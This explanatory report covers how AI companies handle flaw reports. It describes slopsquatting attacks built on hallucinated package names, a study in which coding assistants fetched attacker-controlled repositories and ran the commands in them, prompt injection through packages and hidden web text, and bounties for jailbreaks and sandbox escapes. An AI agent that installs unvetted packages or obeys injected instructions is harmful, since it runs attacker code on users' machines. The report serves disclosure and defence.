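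1. Ana asks a coding model for a program that sorts scanned receipts. The model tells her to install a package with a plausible name that nobody has ever published. The installation fails, and she loses a few minutes.
2. Other people ask similar questions and get the same name. One of them is an attacker looking for such names.
3. The attacker publishes a malicious package under that name.
4. A week later, Ben asks the same question. This time the installation works, and the package steals the passwords stored on his computer.

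Security researchers call this attack *slopsquatting*. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), the word dates from April 2025, but the security researcher Bar Lanyado had documented the attack in 2023.

### How often models invent packages

The usual baseline is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), a study of 576,000 code samples from 16 models. About half of the tasks came from popular questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. The researchers identified the packages each sample needed, partly by asking the model that wrote it, and checked every name against a list of real packages.

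Of 2.23 million recommended packages, 19.7% did not exist. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, averaged 5.2%, and the open ones averaged 21.7%. In a smaller test, Spracklen and colleagues repeated 500 questions that had produced an invented name, asking each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the questions and never for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the persistent names by repeating a question a few times.

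In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package references were invented, about the same rate as for OpenAI's models two years earlier. Companies have released stronger models since, and Churilov did not test agents that can look packages up.

All five models had 104 invented package names in common. A single malicious package registered under one of these names could therefore reach users of four companies' models. An outsider can't register every name, though, because PyPI prohibits some and npm lets an organization reserve a prefix for its own packages.

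Other open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended. Counting modules that come with Python as missing packages would have raised the figure to 32.3%. Churilov's rates fell by about a fifth after similar corrections, so small differences between studies mean little.

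### What people have registered

Models often told people to install a package called huggingface-cli. The tool is real, but people install it under a different name. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes a test in which Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the wrong name, and another under a meaningless name to show how many downloads came from automated scanners. Lanyado counted more than 30,000 genuine downloads of huggingface-cli in three months.

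*Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and says it is unclear whether they came from generated code. Some may not have, because Lanyado found the wrong command in the instructions for an Alibaba research project, where people could have copied it without using a model.

Another invented name, react-codeshift, spread mainly through files written for AI agents. A model had apparently blended the names of two real packages while writing instructions for agents, and people had copied the files. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, describes claiming the name on npm in January 2026, when 237 GitHub repositories already referred to it. *What is Slopsquatting?*, by Eriksen's colleague Durnas, reports that the empty package then got a couple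 of downloads a day from agents following those instructions.

Both of those packages were harmless. Durnas also describes a malicious npm package, unused-imports, whose name is a shortened version of a real package's. It still had 233 downloads a week in early February. Durnas can't prove that the attacker chose the name because models suggest it.

Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. The models also suggested at least 23 names that attackers had already used for malware, but this doesn't show that the attackers got those names from models. The names may overlap because attackers have long imitated the names of real packages and models make similar mistakes.

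Attackers also don't seem to be rushing to register invented package names. Churilov accidentally left the list of shared names public for six months, and people registered those names no more often than unpublished ones.

### Suggested packages under the bounty rules

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all exclude hallucinations from their security bounties. OpenAI makes an exception for a verifiable security impact on a service its bounty covers, but that wouldn't apply here because malware from an invented package runs on Ben's computer.

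Google's 2023 criteria are slightly less clear. In a clause on misleading inputs, Google rejects incorrect output without a "compelling attack scenario", which implies that a false answer could matter if someone can exploit it. A researcher could show such a scenario by finding a package name that the model repeatedly invents and publishing a harmless test package under that name. Google would probably still reject the report under its explicit exclusion of hallucinations.

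Anthropic also excludes "dependency hijacking", so a reviewer who agreed that the harm went beyond the model's answer could still reject the report. Anthropic doesn't define the term, which usually means taking control of a package that other software relies on.

GitHub's bug bounty excludes security flaws in code that Copilot suggests, whether or not the code contains a hallucination. GitHub explains that Copilot doesn't test its suggestions, which may not work or may use outdated libraries. Researchers can still email examples of vulnerable code to a dedicated address. If Copilot recommends an invented package and a developer installs it, GitHub would treat that as the developer's decision.

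GitHub also owns npm, so it can remove a malicious package there even if its bounty pays nothing for reporting that a model suggested it. But when Churilov tried to report the invented names to npm, npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site sent reports about the registry to a bounty program that Churilov considered unsuitable for academic findings.

### When an agent installs the package

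Users have at least a small chance of noticing a strange package name if they read generated code before running it, but they lose that chance when an agent installs packages without asking.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, studied a closely related mistake. They asked coding assistants to download a popular GitHub project by name, without naming its owner. The assistants often guessed the wrong owner, and an attacker could register an account under the guessed name and publish a malicious project there. The researchers tested how often each assistant would fetch a project from such an address and follow instructions in it to run commands. They made 20 attempts with each product:

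| Assistant | Fetched the researchers' project | Ran the commands |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | 20 | 13 |
| Cline | 11 | 9 |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | 7 | 7 |
| Cursor's command-line tool | 17 | 6 |
| Cursor | 7 | 5 |
| Google's Gemini CLI | 10 | 4 |

The models behind these products had trouble mainly with new projects. When Spira and colleagues queried six models directly, the models gave the wrong owner for 92% of recent trending projects.

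In this attack, a hallucinated package name lets an attacker run commands on the user's computer. The companies' rules on agents could therefore cover the attack, even though the companies exclude the hallucination itself.

GitHub would accept a report that Copilot had installed the package without the usual confirmation, but not a report in which the user had approved a prompt that showed only an unfamiliar name. A report about Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code would go to Microsoft, which might ask whether the user had trusted the folder.

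A report that Claude Code skipped the permission prompt before installing a package should qualify under Anthropic's rules, though Anthropic could still reject it because the rules exclude dependency hijacking. That exclusion makes more sense for packages that Anthropic's own software depends on, but Anthropic doesn't limit it to those.

At OpenAI, the answer may depend on what the attacker puts in the package. If the package contains text that hijacks the agent, the safety bounty's clause on prompt injection applies, but only Windsurf met the clause's 50% threshold in the test above. Copilot Chat's rate was 35%, but it ran the commands every time it fetched the project, so its rate would be 100% if staff counted only those attempts. If the package contains ordinary malware, the researcher would have to rely on the clause about other harmful actions by agents.

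Google's category for rogue actions should cover an attack that changes the victim's data. For Antigravity, Google might call the finding a known issue. The researcher could answer that this attack starts earlier than the attacks Google already lists, because the model generates the attacker's address before it has read anything the attacker wrote.

### Who else could stop the attack

Inventing a package name doesn't cross a trust boundary, and most invented names never become dangerous. An attack also needs a registry to accept a malicious package under that name and someone to install it. People make the same mistake without AI. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recalls following a software project's documentation that told readers to run a package that didn't exist. People don't expect a documentation writer to pay a bounty for such an error.

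Paying a bounty for each invented name would also be unmanageable. Spracklen and colleagues found 205,474 different names, and anyone with access to a model could produce more.

The other defenses are weaker than this argument makes them seem. Eriksen points out that npm's confirmation prompt shows a package's name and version but nothing that would help a user judge whether it is genuine. Such a prompt offers little protection by the standard Google applies to its Chrome agent, which is an "effective opportunity" to refuse.

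Registries can block names and remove malware, but attackers can publish quickly. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes attackers who generated npm accounts and published a few packages from each.

Companies have paid bounties for a similar attack on themselves. In 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan revealed that some companies' systems could mistake a public package for a private one with the same name. Birsan had published such packages, which the companies' systems installed, and earned over $130,000 in bounties, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*. Those companies were the victims and could correct their own settings. With an invented package, the victim is a customer who followed the AI company's advice, and the malicious code is on a registry that the AI company doesn't run.

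That explains why an AI company has less reason to pay, but it doesn't make the harm a content issue. The attacker harms Ben, a third party, by running code on his computer without permission. The finding would pass Microsoft's test of harm to another user once Ben installs the package, but not when the model first writes the package's name.

### Whether checking the registry is a fix

Invented package names look like an exception to OpenAI's fixability argument, because software can check whether a package exists. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes eliminating invented names completely by checking package names as the model writes them.

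Simply checking whether a package exists catches names that nobody has registered, but installing those would fail anyway. Once an attacker registers the name, the package passes the check. Spracklen and colleagues called such checks ineffective for this reason. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that half of the packages its detector flagged as hallucinations were already on PyPI, many under names that resembled well-known projects.

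Checking names early is still useful because it can stop a wrong one from spreading. If someone had checked react-codeshift before publishing the agents' instructions, hundreds of repositories might not have copied the name. To stop an attack already under way, the software also has to judge whether the package is trustworthy. Durnas recommends looking at who published it and when. An agent could refuse any package less than a month old unless the user specifically approved it. This would delay some legitimate installations, and an attacker could wait out the month, but registries would have more time to find the malware.

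Agents can also look for the right package before they install anything. Spira and colleagues found that searching first greatly reduced wrong guesses, and suggest that developers require it. In the study of eight open models, giving them retrieved information cut the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. TrendAI's *slopsquatting when ai agents hallucinate malicious packages* likewise concludes that live checks reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

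According to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*, the AI code editors Cursor, Windsurf and Antigravity recommended extensions that did not exist in the registry they used. The editors had inherited these recommendations from Microsoft's VS Code, so no model had invented the names. Anyone could have claimed the missing names and uploaded malicious extensions under them.

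The security company Koi reported this in late November 2025. TechLife writes that Cursor fixed the problem on December 1, while Google first dismissed the report as "infeasible", then removed 13 recommendations on December 26. The danger to users was much the same as with an invented package, but engineers could delete the bad entries from a list. With an invented package, they would have to add a rule to the software that installs it. A researcher who then got around that rule would have found an ordinary bug, even though the model had made up the name.

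## Where companies send reports that their security bounties exclude

Companies want reports of many flaws that their security bounties exclude, but they collect those reports elsewhere. Suppose Ana wonders whether her name affects what salary a chatbot tells her to request for an engineering job. She asks 1,000 times with a man's name and 1,000 times with a woman's, pairs the answers, and finds that the woman gets the lower figure in 600 pairs. This bias could cost people money, but nobody has gained access to anything, so OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, GitHub and Meta would probably all reject her report under their security bounties.

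In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors, 48 of which mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Those vendors listed harmful or insecure output as in scope 10 times and out of scope 12 times. The travel company Skyscanner gives researchers a sample query for testing its AI for bias. Eight vendors had what Piao and colleagues call a back channel, such as a form or an email address that accepts AI reports but pays nothing.

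### One biased answer at five companies

None of the five companies clearly promises Ana a reply, and only OpenAI explicitly extends safe harbor to research like hers.

| Company | Where her report would go | Reply | Payment | Safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model behavior form | No promise in its bounty rules | No | Yes, if she follows the bounty rules |
| Google | Feedback button | No promise | None offered | Not addressed for feedback |
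| Anthropic | Email address for model problems | No promise for that address | None offered | Worded for vulnerabilities |
| GitHub | No obvious place | No promise | None offered | Not addressed in the Copilot rules |
| Meta | Reporting forms for Meta AI | No promise | None offered | Worded for security issues |

OpenAI says its researchers can use reports sent through the form to improve the model. People who submit examples through a related feedback form agree to let OpenAI use those examples for training and evaluation. Training on them may help reduce the bias, but if OpenAI trained a model on Ana's questions, she would need new ones to find out whether the bias was gone or only the answers to her original questions had changed.

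In *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complains that people who send detailed reports probably won't hear back, and suggests automatic replies with labels such as "duplicate" or "resolved". One thread is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats reports, but the suggestion is sensible and would take little effort.

OpenAI's safety bounty probably wouldn't help Ana. Bad salary advice arguably harms the user directly, but OpenAI also wants discrete steps that would fix the flaw, and there may be no such steps for a bias spread across a model's answers. Staff can move reports between the safety and security bounties, but OpenAI makes no such commitment about the feedback form.

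At Google, Ana would sign in, click "Bad response" under an answer, and choose a reason. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, Google receives the conversation with the feedback, including any personal content that Gemini took from connected apps. Trained staff review feedback, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Disconnecting it protects Ana's privacy but would make it harder for Google to reply to her. The button is also a poor fit for her finding, because she would be rating one response and the bias shows only across hundreds.

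Anthropic has published two addresses that might fit Ana's finding. Its bounty rules direct safety issues and jailbreaks to one with "bugbounty" in its name, but offer no payment for those reports. In documentation from September 2025, Anthropic gave another address for "erroneous, biased, or even offensive responses", which describes Ana's finding exactly. In its bounty rules, Anthropic promises to reply within three business days to people who report potential vulnerabilities, which may not cover her finding. Rehberger, who sent his report on Claude's memory to the address for model problems, says he never got an answer.

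In *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate a safety issue. It also invites complaints about safeguards that hinder users, which a security team would have little reason to collect.

GitHub accepts examples of vulnerable code at its address for unsafe suggestions. Salary advice would be off-topic for a coding assistant, and GitHub excludes off-topic conversations from its bounty. If Copilot instead wrote a hiring program that gave women lower scores, the code would be unfair but not vulnerable in the usual sense. GitHub doesn't say whether it wants such examples.

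Meta directs feedback outside its bounty's scope to other channels. One of its help pages has a form for reporting a source or link that Meta AI used, and points to instructions for reporting other content. The form may not fit a report about a biased salary figure, for example, because Meta AI may not cite a source for it.

Meta would give Ana much more legal protection if she had found a security flaw. In its *Terms & conditions*, Meta promises not to sue researchers who comply, waives conflicting terms of service for security research, and says it will publicly confirm that it authorized the work if someone else sues. These promises are unusually concrete, but Meta makes them to people reporting "a security issue".

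### Microsoft's content categories

Unlike the other five, Microsoft describes the content problems it may investigate in the same document as its AI bug bar. In 2023, it asked researchers to use the product's feedback channel to report manipulated responses that appeared only to them. It now says it "actively" welcomes submissions on safety and societal harm.

Its list has eleven categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
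- information integrity
- election integrity
- sexual content
- hate speech
- self-harm
- inciting violence
- inappropriate language
- fairness
- malicious uses
- child sexual exploitation and abuse material

Ana's finding fits the fairness category, which covers unequal treatment or biased outcomes based on demographic characteristics. Microsoft may still decide not to investigate. It decides whether a content issue is in scope by considering the depth of the response, the availability of the information, and how the user interacted with the model. It focuses on finished services and pays less attention to experimental or internal systems.

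The definitions also set different tests. For weapons, the output must contain information that isn't readily available to the public. For malicious uses, it must significantly reduce the effort, expertise or resources that someone needs to do harm. Both tests depend on what the model adds, as Google's abuse rules did.

Information integrity covers false or misleading content "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding", so an ordinary hallucination wouldn't qualify. Fairness doesn't require intent, so Ana wouldn't need to show that anyone wanted the chatbot to disadvantage women.

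Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of content issues. A report about nerve agents and one about swearing could both be in scope, and researchers can't tell from the classification which would come first. Microsoft's Copilot bounty ties rewards to severity, so being "in scope for investigation" probably doesn't make a content issue eligible for a reward.

Microsoft's security team can't accept reports of child abuse material. It directs people to the reporting features in Microsoft's products or to a company page called Report a Concern. Microsoft doesn't explain why, but possessing or sending such material is a serious crime in many countries, so requiring the usual proof could put both the researcher and the reviewer in legal danger.

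### The case for separate channels

Security staff can often confirm an ordinary bug, such as a missing permission check, with two test accounts, but they would need a statistical test to confirm Ana's report of bias. If she had compared only 20 pairs of answers and the woman had received the lower figure in 12, the result would mean little. A split at least that uneven against the woman would occur about 25% of the time even if the chatbot treated both names alike. If the woman received the lower figure in 600 of 1,000 pairs, chance is not a plausible explanation.

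Companies may also struggle to reproduce a single answer from a model. In its 2024 review, Google wrote that even a clear report with a video was sometimes not enough to reproduce an issue. Closely related models can respond differently, and an issue can disappear and come back as the company adjusts a model. This supports Google's preference for its feedback button, which records the model version and the context.

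People who train and evaluate models would also need to look at Ana's finding, and their changes can have side effects. Another user in the OpenAI forum thread points out that a model trained to refuse jailbreaks based on fictional characters might also refuse harmless role-play.

These are good reasons to have separate staff and perhaps separate forms, but they don't explain why companies don't say what happens to a report next. A company could acknowledge Ana's report, give it a reference number, and tell her whether anyone had reproduced the bias, without paying her or promising a fix. The comparison of vendors suggests that companies don't do this because they have other priorities. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mentioned AI made some commitment about response times, compared with 31% of the others.

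Content problems are also a large share of known AI failures. Among about 320 public incidents involving the vendors in the study, discrimination and toxicity made up 26%, and misinformation another 15%. The incidents come from a database that relies heavily on news coverage and public submissions, so it probably overrepresents visible problems and misses security flaws that companies quietly fixed. Even so, biased and false answers appear common enough to need a proper reporting system.

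### A common system for reporting flaws

The main proposal for change is a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Its first authors are Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and Ruth Appel, a researcher at Stanford, and their coauthors come from more than a dozen institutions. The problem they want to solve, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), is that people who find a flaw either email the developer privately, and may never hear of it again, or publicize it on social media. Longpre says neither approach ensures a fix.

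The first of the paper's three recommendations is a standard report form, with rules of good conduct such as doing no harm to users and protecting their privacy. The form includes elements from software security that help staff reproduce flaws and decide which to handle first. It would suit Ana better than a thumbs-down button if it had room for her to describe all 2,000 questions.

The second is a broader safe harbor that would give good-faith researchers legal protection from lawsuits and technical protection from punitive bans. A promise not to sue wouldn't help Ana much if the company's automated systems closed her account after she sent 2,000 nearly identical questions. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets, two of the paper's coauthors, add that terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data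 collection", and Ana's experiment could easily count as the latter.

The third recommendation is a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts to address them. Appel argues that flaws often transfer between systems trained on similar data or built in similar ways. With the center, Ana would report the salary bias once, and every developer whose model might share it would hear about it. Currently, she would have to find the right form and repeat the work for each chatbot.

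A shared center would be harder to run for flaws that could be dangerous to publish, such as a working universal jailbreak, than for harmless disclosures such as a salary bias. The danger would be greater if several models shared the weakness. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as a flaw, and their bounty rules often differ on this. Cohen and Sherrets work for HackerOne, which sells reporting programs to companies and could gain business if the idea spread. Their endorsement should therefore be read with some care, though this doesn't weaken the argument about transferable flaws.

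#### What has changed since 2025

The clearest progress is on safe harbor. HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20 (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. The safe harbor covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

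In its guide for companies, HackerOne cites the Longpre paper among the recommendations behind the framework. HackerOne says the framework covers research into unintended outputs and attempts to get around safety measures, so it should cover Ana's experiment. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, likewise describes it as a voluntary framework that includes people who study safety and other unexpected behavior.

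HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but companies have to opt in to its safe harbor for AI. Opting in doesn't change a program's scope. So a company could promise not to sue Ana for testing its chatbot but still refuse to investigate her report or pay for it.

HackerOne named no adopters at the launch, and it is unclear how many companies have signed up since. Anthropic runs its bounty on HackerOne, but its May 2026 rules contain their own safe harbor, which lets Anthropic alone decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne argues against this arrangement in its guide, recommending that the two sides try to agree and turn to accepted standards if they can't.

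Legislation hasn't made these promises unnecessary. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten US state bills on advanced AI and finds that none includes a safe harbor for AI-assisted security research. Whether researchers may use AI in security research is a narrower question than whether they may test an AI system for bias, but they increasingly do both at once.

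Coordination has moved more slowly. *FLARE-AI* (2026) compares existing systems for reporting AI flaws, describes them as fragmented, and presents a new one meant to improve coordination. In August 2026, members of an industry alliance published a draft plan for confidentially sharing lessons from AI security incidents, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The plan was still open for comment, and it would leave out Ana's finding because it focuses on security incidents.

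Some outside evaluators have written their own disclosure rules. Transluce, which tests AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, but defines them differently from the companies. It treats universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities and gives developers advance notice of them. To qualify as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be widely agreed to be undesirable, give attackers meaningful help toward near-term harm, and have a feasible technical fix. Most other problems with model behavior count as behavioral flaws, almost certainly including the salary bias.

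### 0DIN, an outside buyer

A researcher whose jailbreak the developer won't pay for may be able to sell it to 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program for other companies' AI products. Under 0DIN's rules for model flaws, the flaw must be in the model itself and not in the software around it, which is nearly the reverse of the rules in Anthropic's security bounty.

0DIN pays $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards, $2,500 for an escape from a model's code sandbox, and $5,000 for content manipulation, which means injecting harmful or misleading material into what a model reads or produces. It also sets a $100 reward for a system prompt but seems not to pay it, because it marks that category as not applicable for every model on its list.

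The list has exceptions for particular models. 0DIN doesn't accept jailbreaks that get any Claude model to produce information about illicit substances. For the Grok models, it excludes both those jailbreaks and copyright violations. 0DIN doesn't explain the exceptions, but it may not want to keep buying jailbreaks that are too easy to find.

0DIN has a separate list for applications such as Cursor, Windsurf, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Antigravity. A flaw in these applications must begin with prompt injection and let the attacker read or change data or run commands without authorization. If only the model's output changes, 0DIN treats the report as a model flaw. Microsoft and Google make a similar distinction, but 0DIN may pay for both kinds of report.

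Researchers can first send 0DIN a short summary. 0DIN aims to tell them within three business days whether the flaw is in scope and roughly how much it might pay them. Researchers can wait for that answer before deciding whether to submit the details. 0DIN tries to validate the full report within two weeks and pays within 30 days of signing a contract. It then contacts the developer, which can choose to receive the complete report.

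0DIN's payment rules also address Google's complaint that duplicate jailbreaks are hard to handle. For a low-severity flaw, the first person to report it gets the full reward, the second gets half, and the third gets 20%. Anyone who reports it later gets credit but no money. If the full reward is $500, 0DIN pays $850 in total for three reports of the same jailbreak. Staff still have to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, but if they wrongly call the second one a duplicate, the researcher who reported it loses half the reward instead of all of it.

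Selling a flaw to 0DIN doesn't guarantee that the developer will fix it. If the developer of an AI application responds, 0DIN gives it up to 120 days before publishing the flaw. 0DIN publishes model flaws only once it judges that they no longer materially affect mainstream models, so it might never publish a jailbreak that keeps working. 0DIN also can't waive another company's right to sue or close an account, so the researcher still depends on the developer's own safe harbor.

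Ana probably couldn't sell her finding to 0DIN either, because it has no category for bias and her ordinary question about pay didn't bypass any safeguard. Her chances would be better if she found that hidden text on a job site could reliably make the chatbot suggest lower salaries to women, because 0DIN could treat that as content manipulation.
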